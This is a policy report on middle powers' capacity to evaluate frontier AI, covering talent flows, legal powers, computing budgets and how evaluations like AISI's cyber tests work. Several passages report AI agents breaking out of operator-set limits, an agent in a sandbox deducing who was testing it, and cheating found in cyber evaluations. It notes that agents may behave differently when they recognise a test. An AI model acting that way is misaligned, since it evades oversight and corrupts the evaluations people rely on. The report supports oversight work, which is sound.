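# Talent loss and middle powers' capacity to evaluate and govern frontier AI

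## The claim that other governments lack the people to oversee frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few firms, most of them American, build these models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. Some governments elsewhere have begun to hire their own testers. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports having more than 100 technical staff and usually gets to examine leading models before their public release. In September 2026, however, the American developer Anthropic gave a group of US organisations access to a new model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to AISI. That had not happened before with an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

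AISI had testers but no model to test. This fits poorly with the common explanation that governments outside the United States oversee frontier AI so weakly because they lack specialists. On this account, other governments cannot hire the specialists because American firms employ them. Without specialists, those governments cannot test models or check what developers tell them about safety, which leaves them with little to bargain with.

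Parts of this argument are well supported. In a 2026 comparison of countries, the consultancy BCG attributed the American lead in AI to strength in talent and in deploying capital. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argue in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that a government must assemble the right skills before it can manage AI safety.

American firms could employ most of the world's AI specialists and still leave enough for governments in London or Tokyo to hire. A firm that builds and sells frontier models employs thousands of people, but a national testing body can do useful work with a hundred or so. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* credits Europe, Japan, South Korea and others with enough combined talent and capital to avoid outright subordination to the United States or China. That judgment covers whole economies, however, and a country with many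 good engineers may still have very few who have tested a frontier model.

### Who needs to test, and what testing means

The governments in question are mostly those of middle powers, which have substantial institutions and industry but do not lead in building frontier AI. In practice, these are the countries below the United States and China. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* places Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe in the group, and WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* gives the UK and Canada as examples.

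Writers disagree about what these countries should aim for. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, want them to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies and leave building it to others. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues instead that a partnership of "bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models itself. Both plans require people who can evaluate models. A country that runs its hospitals or tax offices on foreign AI has to know what it has bought, perhaps more than a country that builds its own. Chatham House, the London policy institute, advises countries that align themselves with one of the AI superpowers to keep enough domestic technical capacity to monitor and evaluate foreign systems, so that they still have options if the terms get worse.

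An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. For example, AISI tests hacking ability by measuring how long a cyber task a model can reliably complete. Results it published in May 2026 showed that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of the trend. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, gave Parliament those figures in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026).

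An audit is a check by an outside party of a developer's models, records or safety claims against a stated standard. Audits overlap with evaluations, but an auditor might spend weeks on a firm's logs and internal reports and never run the model. An evaluator can report that a model completed a ten-hour hacking task and leave others to decide whether that is acceptable, but an auditor needs a standard to judge it against. The UK has not set one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified gaps in British policy that include missing definitions of acceptable harm and a lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims.

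An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks, whatever its official name. AISI was the first. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and notes that several of these institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. A country that starts an institute today therefore does not have to write its testing software from scratch, so it needs somewhat fewer engineers.

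### Other explanations for weak oversight

People often confuse low public pay with a shortage of talent, but the two explanations differ in who can fix the problem. If specialists would come for a better salary, a finance ministry can end the shortage by raising pay, and it matters much less that American firms employ so many of them. AISI's record suggests that a government need not match the market, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with recruiting top technical people for less than the private sector pays.

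Slow hiring is also within a government's control. A researcher who would accept the lower salary may still take another job while a civil-service panel is deciding. From outside, this looks like a talent shortage, since the post stays empty either way. An observer can tell the two apart only from records of who applied, who received an offer and who turned it down.

AISI also cannot compel developers to give it access to their models, a problem that predates Mythos 5.1. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a Commons committee inquiry in 2024 found that the new institute had failed to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite what the firms had agreed the previous November. More staff would not have given the institute access to those models.

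Open-weight models offer a way to separate this problem from a shortage of people. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, so no developer can stop a government from testing them. If a government leaves important open-weight models untested, the cause must be too few people, too little computing power, or a decision to spend the effort elsewhere. Chinese developers release many of these models, and MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expect their low cost to speed adoption worldwide.

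A government without legal powers would be weak even if it had a full staff and a copy of every model. The same committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of a statutory right to model access, mandatory incident reporting and a power to restrict or halt deployment. None of the ten is a shortage of staff, though independent verification would require people. The MPs did treat talent and the voluntary cooperation of developers as conditions of AISI's success so far, and asked the government to protect both. They also pointed out that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond British jurisdiction. A British statute could therefore only partly close the gaps.

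The last rival explanation is a shortage of computing power, which evaluators need to run a model many times on long tasks. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. These figures matter more for building models than for testing them, because an evaluator uses a small fraction of the computing power a developer does. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. A newer institute in a smaller country may have no such access, and could run short of computing power before it runs short of staff.

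Several of these causes probably operate together in most countries, but comparing cases helps to separate them. Britain's AISI has many technical staff but no legal power over developers, while the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has legal powers but a small technical staff. AISI should get more out of developers if expertise is the main constraint, and the AI Office should get more if law is.

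### Testing, enforcing and negotiating

"Oversight" covers several jobs, and a government can be short of people for one while it has enough for another.

Testing needs machine-learning researchers, and software engineers to build the environments in which models run. It also needs people who know the danger in question, such as a virologist who can tell whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. Some of this knowledge exists outside AI firms. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among AISI's partners in a February 2025 letter to Parliament. Those bodies had weapons scientists and security specialists long before frontier AI existed. The shortage that the chain describes is therefore mainly of people who understand the models themselves.

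Enforcing rules takes lawyers, investigators and inspectors. They need enough technical knowledge to demand the right documents and notice evasive answers, but most will never write an evaluation. They also need rules to enforce. AISI is not a regulator, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes many British regulators that each deal with some harms from AI, with no single body to co-ordinate them. Even if the government doubled AISI's staff, it would still have nobody with the authority to order a frontier developer to delay a release.

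Negotiating takes the fewest people. It requires officials who understand what a developer wants and what the state can offer or withhold, supported by a technical adviser. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, records that in late November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, on what they were seeing in their own research. Burnham could ask this without engineers, but judging the answers is harder, and for that he had AISI. Expertise is also only one source of bargaining strength. Chatham House points to market access, energy and geographic position as assets that a country can trade for better terms, none of which depends on hiring researchers. Advisers can also go to work for developers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took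 a senior role at Anthropic in 2026, and the chair of the Commons science committee questioned the arrangement in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

### From Bletchley Park to late 2026

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the AI Safety Institute grew out of the commitments that governments and firms made there. The US Commerce Department announced an American institute the same month. The British institute relied from the start on developers agreeing to let it test their models, which no law required them to do. Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto and again in that year's King's Speech. By October 2026 the government had introduced no such legislation, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). Ministers had gained a power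 to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the British body would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. He also told it to test models wherever they came from, open or closed. In June the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute's new focus also changed its staffing problem, because it can draw on the security services for work on weapons and crime in a way it could not for work on bias.

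Several times during the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of the limits their operators had set. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported incidents. AISI's happened during one of its own evaluations, and Narayan told Parliament that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. Evaluating frontier models had become risky, and a government that attempts it with inexperienced staff may cause the kind of accident it hopes to prevent.

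Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reported that later that September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. The White House had dropped the request by 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing use of AI to build its successors. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view, which they called highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Burnham published the letter the next day. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, which would include independent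 checks on developers, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. If that offer leads to substantial help, some governments that could not hire such testers themselves may be able to use AISI's.

Britain is unusual among middle powers because Google DeepMind, one of the few laboratories that build frontier models, has its headquarters in London. Many of the relevant specialists therefore already live within commuting distance of Whitehall and can join the government without emigrating. In mid-2026 AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But Google DeepMind also competes with AISI for staff, and its parent company is American, so ministers do not control it. Few other middle powers have a frontier laboratory at all, and AISI's success in hiring is weak evidence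 that a country without one could do the same.

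## Measuring the loss of AI talent

Estimates of how many AI specialists a country has vary several-fold with the definition. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives 34,370 leading AI authors and inventors for the UK in 2025. Interface, a Berlin think tank, counted roughly 145,000 British AI professionals, according to Euronews (2026). The smaller figure covers people who have contributed to research, datasets or new models, while the larger one also includes software developers and people in less technical jobs. Neither figure shows how many of these people can test a frontier model.

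### Papers, profiles and surveys

One common method tracks researchers who publish at AI conferences. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, sampled 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. It recorded the country where each author earned a first degree, as a rough proxy for nationality, as well as where they did graduate study and who employed them. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 59% of those authors worked at American institutions, 11% at Chinese ones and 10% at European ones. When the institute repeated the study for NeurIPS 2022, the American share was 42% and the Chinese share 28%.

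MacroPolo's repeat of the study, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, also shows where researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees. The share with first degrees from the United States or China rose from 58% in 2019 to 75%, while the share from other countries, including middle powers, fell from 42% to 25%. A growing drain from Europe or Canada would normally have raised the share from other countries, but the data end in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

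AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) reports author affiliations at the April 2026 meeting of ICLR, another leading conference. Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of affiliations on poster papers and 30% on oral papers, a status that only 4% of papers receive. American institutions accounted for about 30% and 40%, respectively. The largest European contributions came from the UK and Switzerland. Among the top 100 institutions, those in Singapore and South Korea rivalled the output of the whole EU.

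Affiliations are an imperfect guide to where people work. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper, found that many leading authors combine a university post with a position at a major AI laboratory. It counts both employers, so a professor who spends most of the week at a company still adds to the university's total.

Frontier laboratories also keep much of their work private, which is a bigger problem. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025, and developers released 80 of them without the training code. In conference data, a researcher who joins such a firm and stops publishing looks like someone who has left the field. Someone who has spent three years testing unreleased models may have no papers, but a safety institute would want that person more than it would want most conference authors.

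Some of these people appear in career profiles. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the think tank Interface, uses public profiles compiled by the company Revelio Labs to sort 1.6 million AI professionals into three tiers by technical depth. In September 2025, Germany had more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in the top tier, 75,000 software and data professionals in the second, and nearly 25,000 AI-literate workers in the third. But a profile lists an employer and a job title, and an "AI engineer" might train frontier models or connect a bank's chatbot to its customer records.

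Job titles may also explain some large changes from one year to the next. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* reports that Interface's top tier grew by 65% in Germany and 117% in Italy in a single year, and shrank by 45% in France. The article warns that some of these changes could come from the method. Interface has other evidence of French decline, such as a 15.9% fall in visas for salaried workers in 2025, but none of it suggests a loss close to 45%.

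Stanford HAI's numbers come from the data company Zeki, which has identified 658,000 people in 21 countries, excluding China, by their papers, data and models. Zeki follows their careers through public records. People often update their profiles late, and according to Stanford HAI's appendix, Zeki assumes anyone without a newer entry still lives at their last known address. A researcher who moved from Toronto to California last spring may therefore still be counted in Canada, and the reported flows for the latest year are probably too low.

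Surveys can record why people want to move, but wanting to move is a poor predictor of moving. RIETI's *China in Transition* cites a March 2025 poll by the journal *Nature* in which about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States said they were considering leaving. Using Revelio's records, Interface estimates that the share of US workers who switched to a job abroad was nearly 6% in 2025, up from just under 3% in 2021. The two sources cover different groups, but the gap between the figures is wide. Surveys that follow people after graduation can be weakest on those who emigrate. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the main American survey of doctorate holders samples about 10% of past graduates in each round. It reaches fewer of those who live abroad, and they are also less likely to respond.

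### Where leading researchers are, and how many move

Zeki's data allow the most direct comparison between countries. Stanford HAI publishes net movement (arrivals minus departures) as a twelve-month average. The 2025 values are all multiples of one-twelfth, which implies that Zeki averaged monthly headcounts and that multiplying by twelve gives people per year.

| Country | Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net movement in a year | Share of total |
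|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +312 | +0.14% |
| India | 50,460 | −203 | −0.40% |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 | −0.06% |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 | +0.18% |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 | −0.27% |
| France | 18,820 | +1 | about 0 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −31 | −0.47% |
| Japan | 6,280 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −21 | −0.35% |

The net losses are small everywhere, even if late profile updates hide half of them. Some of the totals look doubtful. Zeki counts fewer leading AI people in Japan than in Singapore, which has about a twentieth of Japan's population, most likely because many Japanese researchers rarely appear in the sources Zeki uses. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) reports from the same index that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country. That ranking covers only Zeki's 21 countries, which do not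 include China.

The United States' average net gain of AI researchers and developers fell from a peak of 324.6 a month in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Stanford HAI's summary describes an 89% fall since 2017 in the number moving to the country, but the chart in its mobility section shows net movement, which also falls when more people leave. Late updates may also exaggerate the latest drop. Even so, such a steep decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States is drawing talent from other countries faster than before.

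LinkedIn data in the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's report instead show Canada with a net gain of 1.23 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, slightly above the United States (1.22) and ahead of the UK (1.04) and Germany (0.17). Both datasets could be right if Canada is attracting people with AI skills while losing some of its researchers. The LinkedIn figures need some caution, however, because two charts in the report give different gains for Luxembourg in the same year, 5.23 and 7.76 per 10,000 members.

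Countries also differ in how much they rely on people trained elsewhere. Interface found that 49.8% of AI professionals in Germany earned their first degree there, up from 46% a year earlier. The share was 59.1% in Finland and 35.8% in Switzerland. People trained in India make up 19% of the American AI workforce and 8.3% of the EU's.

### Emigration and the move into private firms

A country can lose specialists when they emigrate, or when they leave its universities and public bodies for private firms at home. The table covers only emigration. Even when net emigration is small, a country can be harmed if experienced people leave and beginners replace them. There are signs of this in Europe, which has about 30% more AI talent per head than the United States but a substantial net outflow of senior AI professionals, according to a January 2026 Euronews article.

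Moves into private firms appear to be more common. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites a study of North American publications in which academics who together accounted for 19% of AI citations left for industry between 2000 and 2018. That is about 1% a year, at least double the largest net loss in the table. The comparison is rough, because the study weights people by citations and counts only moves into industry, not moves back. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites an estimate that 25% of AI researchers at the top five institutions in the Nature Index, a ranking of scientific output, go to industry.

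Sheehan and Zhuang's data show moves between countries and moves from universities to companies within the same group of researchers. In 2025, they looked up the 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had studied in China as undergraduates and were working at American institutions in 2019. Ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three to other countries. Of the 87 still in the United States, 41 worked for companies, and many of the 87 had moved from universities to companies since 2019.

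Employers other than universities also lose people this way. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) compares where AI workers and other workers went after leaving the same sectors. In the United States, AI workers from every sector went to technology firms more often than the other workers did. The difference was largest for those leaving consumer industries, manufacturing, healthcare and finance. Hospitals and banks therefore lose some of the people who could check the AI products they buy.

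There is little evidence on governments. Zeki records moves between academia, industry and government, but the mobility charts in the AI Index cover only moves between countries. One indirect sign is that about 1.7% of public-administration job postings in the United States listed AI skills in 2025, against 13.2% in the information sector. A government that advertises so few AI jobs will employ few specialists whether or not firms outbid it.

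Computing power, like pay, is a reason to join a company. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that companies have more computing power than even the top research universities. A safety institute with its own supply, such as AISI, can offer researchers computing power that most universities cannot.

Losing academics to domestic firms affects an institute differently from losing them to other countries. A British academic who joins Google DeepMind leaves the university but could later bring knowledge of how a frontier laboratory operates to AISI. In a country with no such laboratory, the same academic would have to emigrate to get that experience. Moves to local firms still leave fewer independent academics to train successors or review a developer's claims. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) raises the related concern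 that commercial incentives could make public research more like private research and limit how far its benefits spread.

### Why a large national total can hide a shortage

The size of a country's AI talent pool depends on the experience a job requires. In a hypothetical country with 10,000 AI specialists, 100 have worked at a frontier laboratory, and a new safety institute needs 20 people with that experience. The institute needs only 0.2% of the country's specialists but 20% of those with the right background, so hiring them would probably be harder than the national total suggests.

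If ten of the 100 emigrate, the national total falls by 0.1%, too little to notice in the datasets above, but the institute loses a tenth of its candidates. If 15 of the remaining 90 would consider a government job that year, the institute cannot fill its 20 posts even if all 15 accept. Even once those posts are filled, if a quarter of the staff left each year, the institute would need five more people from the same small group annually.

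The answer depends heavily on the 1% figure. If 5% of specialists had frontier experience, the pool would be 500 and the institute would need only 4% of it. The closest published measure is Interface's top tier, which covers about 15% of Germany's AI professionals but includes researchers and engineers at any employer. National rankings that rely on broad totals have the same weakness. A government could get a better number by asking the laboratories how many of its citizens and residents they employ, or by counting qualified applicants when it advertises jobs.

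The example also assumes that the institute recruits only at home and only from frontier laboratories. It could hire foreigners or train capable researchers from other fields. Either would ease the shortage, although the institute would still need people to do the training, and the first few experienced recruits are the hardest to replace.

### Do emigrants return, and do they help from abroad?

Some people who leave come back with better skills, and others may help their home country from abroad. *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2026), a study of graduates of elite universities in all fields, uses the phrase "brain circulation". The circulation is uneven, with the United States receiving 38.4% of those who move abroad. But the next largest destinations are two middle powers, the UK (7.9%) and Canada (6.8%).

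Shvadron and colleagues have the best long-run evidence on how many graduates later leave the United States. They linked American science and engineering doctorates from 1980 to 2019 to the graduates' later publications and used the addresses on those publications to infer when each graduate had left. About 10% had left within five years and 25% within fifteen. For AI, the fifteen-year figure was between 20% and 30%. Foreigners earn a little over 40% of these doctorates, so if nearly all the leavers were foreign, about half of the foreign graduates eventually left. Some of them moved to countries other than their own, and the method misses anyone who joined a laboratory and stopped publishing.

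Other studies report very different rates because they sample different people. Only ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers had moved to Chinese institutions after six years. Johnston and Zegart, in a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, examined 356 researchers named on papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and found that 70.3% of those who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. A sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will include many people who returned to China and miss those who stayed away. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people already working in the United States, so their figure is the better guide to how likely an emigrant is to return.

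China could also offer returning researchers frontier work. Yang Zhilin went back after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. Sheehan and Zhuang note that China had few such opportunities five or ten years ago. Most middle powers still have few, so China's experience is a doubtful precedent for them. Europe may be starting to attract people anyway. Interface found that, for the first time in years, more AI professionals had recently moved from the United States to Europe than the other way, but its figure does not separate returning Europeans from Americans and others.

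The evidence that emigrants help the country they left is weaker. Shvadron and colleagues compared which countries' patents cited a scientist's work before and after the scientist moved. When a graduate left the United States, the American share of those citations fell from about 70% to 50%, and the new country's share rose from 2% to 10%. Shvadron and colleagues stress how much the United States still gains from people who leave, but 50% is also the American share of patent citations to foreign science in general. The emigrants' old ties therefore bring no visible advantage beyond what American firms get from any foreign research. A middle power with fewer such firms should expect to gain less from its emigrants. The rise from 2% to 10% suggests that a country benefits mainly from having the scientist there.

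Much of what an evaluator needs to know is not public, unlike patents and papers. An emigrant at a frontier laboratory can explain published methods to former colleagues, but probably cannot tell them how the firm tests its unreleased models. A government that wants that knowledge has to hire someone who has it or get the developer to share it. It could wait for emigrants to return, but the American figures suggest that most of those who do will take more than five years.

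## The people, computing power and time a model evaluation needs

Some parts of a test require an evaluator with frontier-laboratory experience, and others don't. AISI's latest large test, of whether a model can hack into a company, involves nearly all of these parts. In it, an AI agent attacks a simulated computer network, or cyber range, called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title broke into the network in every run they completed, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

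The table lists the steps of such an evaluation and the people they require. Its last column is an inference from the work involved.

| Step | Skills | Where people with these skills mostly work |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the threat | Knowledge of how attackers operate | Security services, defence laboratories |
| Write the tasks | Hacking, virology, chemistry | Security firms, universities, government laboratories |
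| Build the test environment | Software and security engineering | Technology firms of many kinds |
| Elicit the model's ability | Agent design, long experience with the newest models | Frontier laboratories, a few outside evaluators |
| Compare with human experts | Study design, recruiting participants | Universities |
| Analyse the results | Statistics, reading records of agents' work | Universities for statistics, frontier laboratories for agent records |
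| Report the results | Clear writing, judging what is safe to publish | Government |

### Choosing the threat and building the test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model could do itself or enable a particular actor to do, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Evaluators therefore have to choose an attacker and a harm before they write any tasks. AISI makes these choices with help from its national security partners, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

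The Zero Energy range simulates a well-protected business. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, describes a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and reports that experts spent five months building its network. The NCSC advised on the work. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the builders designed the network around likely threats, put the design through a security review and did not deliberately add a way in. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, simulated a small company with weak defences.

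Leaving out a planted route makes the test more realistic but also harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told from the scores alone whether the models were weak or the network had no usable flaw. It would have needed experienced hackers to judge.

For chemistry and biology, specialists write questions as well as practical tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts, most with doctorates, scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Many universities have people who could write such questions, so a middle power can often find question writers without competing with OpenAI for staff.

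Engineers then build a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent away from other systems. They may also need to hide what the sandbox is for, because an agent that recognises a test could behave differently. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the organisation running it, the identity of one operator and the timing of some of the institute's research, even though the engineers had taken countermeasures. Many security engineers know how to isolate a program, but few have had to hide a test's purpose from the program being tested.

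### Getting a model to show its full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools and enough computing power. Testers connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, read the results and plan what to do next. They may also ask the developer to switch off filters that block dangerous requests. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what the public versions would do.

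Frontier-laboratory staff probably have their greatest advantage in recognising which of a model's failures a better prompt or tool would fix, because they work with the model while it is still in training. An outsider who sees the same failure may conclude that the model lacks the ability. Changing the scaffold alone can make a large difference. In late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside AISI raised success rates on a public software-engineering benchmark by almost 40% over a basic one, although AISI saw signs a year later that the gap was closing.

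A simpler method is to let the model work for longer. Testers usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may process in one attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI with the security company Irregular, warned that testers need to set high token limits to see what recent models can do.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this in other fields. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models tasks from five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with automated feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. In each attempt, the model could submit new answers repeatedly and summarise its earlier work when it grew too long. The table shows how much average scores rose when the researchers exceeded the usual budgets.

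| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

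The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it comes from only 12 problems and McFadyen and colleagues give a margin of 11 points either side. The two software benchmarks gained little because testers already allow models so many tokens on them. AISI's July 2026 summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that scores on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores barely changed even when the token limit rose more than 600-fold. The institute suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

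Larger token budgets had a large effect on cyber tests, where hackers can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's main cyber suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million. When AISI raised the budget for the newest models from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task they could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of expert work to 14.

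The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. The five-month doubling time that Narayan gave Parliament in May closely matches an AISI estimate of 4.7 months, made with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute found a trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year when it allowed 50 million tokens. An official who saw only the figure from the lower limit would have overestimated how much time the government had to prepare.

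Larger token budgets are affordable for most current tests. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or 535 runs and at most about 27 billion tokens for each model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives an estimated computing cost of $50 for the model's quickest run on Zero Energy. If every run cost that much, the 535 runs would cost about $27,000, much less than a year's pay for one of the engineers needed to run the evaluation.

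Costs would rise steeply with longer tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that would take a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. For open-weight models, an institute must also own or rent the hardware to run them. Cheap tests can still be useful. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs with a limit of 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. A small institute could use such tests to decide which models deserve a full evaluation. They would not reliably reveal new abilities, because the study found it hard to predict which new tasks a model would solve.

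### Comparing models with people and reading the scores

A model's score is more informative when evaluators know how well people do on the same tasks. They can have experts attempt the tasks, as AISI did for its science questions, or ask experts how long the tasks would take, as it did for cyber tasks. Estimates are cheaper but depend on the experts' judgement. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, argues in a July 2026 note that comparisons with human ability help evaluators generalise to entirely new tasks. It also warns that many such benchmarks stop being useful as models become very good.

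Zero Energy's success rate already cannot show how much better the next model is, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and both newer models always did. The test took five months of expert work to produce, and the best models passed it the first time they tried. A single set of tests will not stay useful for years, so an institute always needs task writers, whether as employees or contractors.

Small numbers of attempts also limit what a score can show. If a model succeeds in 30 of 50 independent attempts, its success rate is 60%, with a standard error of

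√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

If a model scores 60% in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points either side, from 46% to 74%. If another model scored 50% in 50 attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many attempts.

Repeating a task provides less evidence about how a model would do on other tasks than trying a new one, because a model that succeeds at a task once will often succeed again. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, 50 attempts split evenly across five tasks carry about as much information as nine independent attempts (50 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)), and the margin of error grows to about 32 points. AISI normally repeated each task ten times per model for its 2025 Trends Report, so the number of different tasks matters as much as the number of runs.

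Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about a model's true success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about one time in twenty. All 12 attempts were also on the same network, so they don't show how often the model would break into others.

No statistical method can correct for a flawed test. Thesis9 notes that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that the simulated company had no security team to stop the model. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Analysts therefore have to read the transcripts, step-by-step records of what an agent did, to check whether it really solved the task. A university statistician could quickly learn to calculate the margins, but spotting a false success takes someone who has watched many agents work.

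Officials then have to explain the findings without overstating them or helping an attacker. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks private. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That advice would be misleading if readers thought the result came from the public version of the model, so officials should report the test conditions with the score.

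### Inspect and the Frontier AI Trends Report

In April 2024, AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use and modify. Evaluators supply the tasks, a scaffold and a scoring method, and Inspect runs and records the attempts. The institute later added dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for building sandboxes, and Inspect Scout, a program for analysing transcripts. In June 2026 it published more of its research software.

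AISI's researchers and several other countries' institutes use Inspect. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment in Inspect and used its standard method for summarising an agent's earlier work. A new institute can therefore copy much of this approach without hiring anyone from a frontier laboratory. The free evaluations are less of a substitute for staff, because developers can train models on public tasks. An institute still needs people to write private tasks, or a partner willing to share them.

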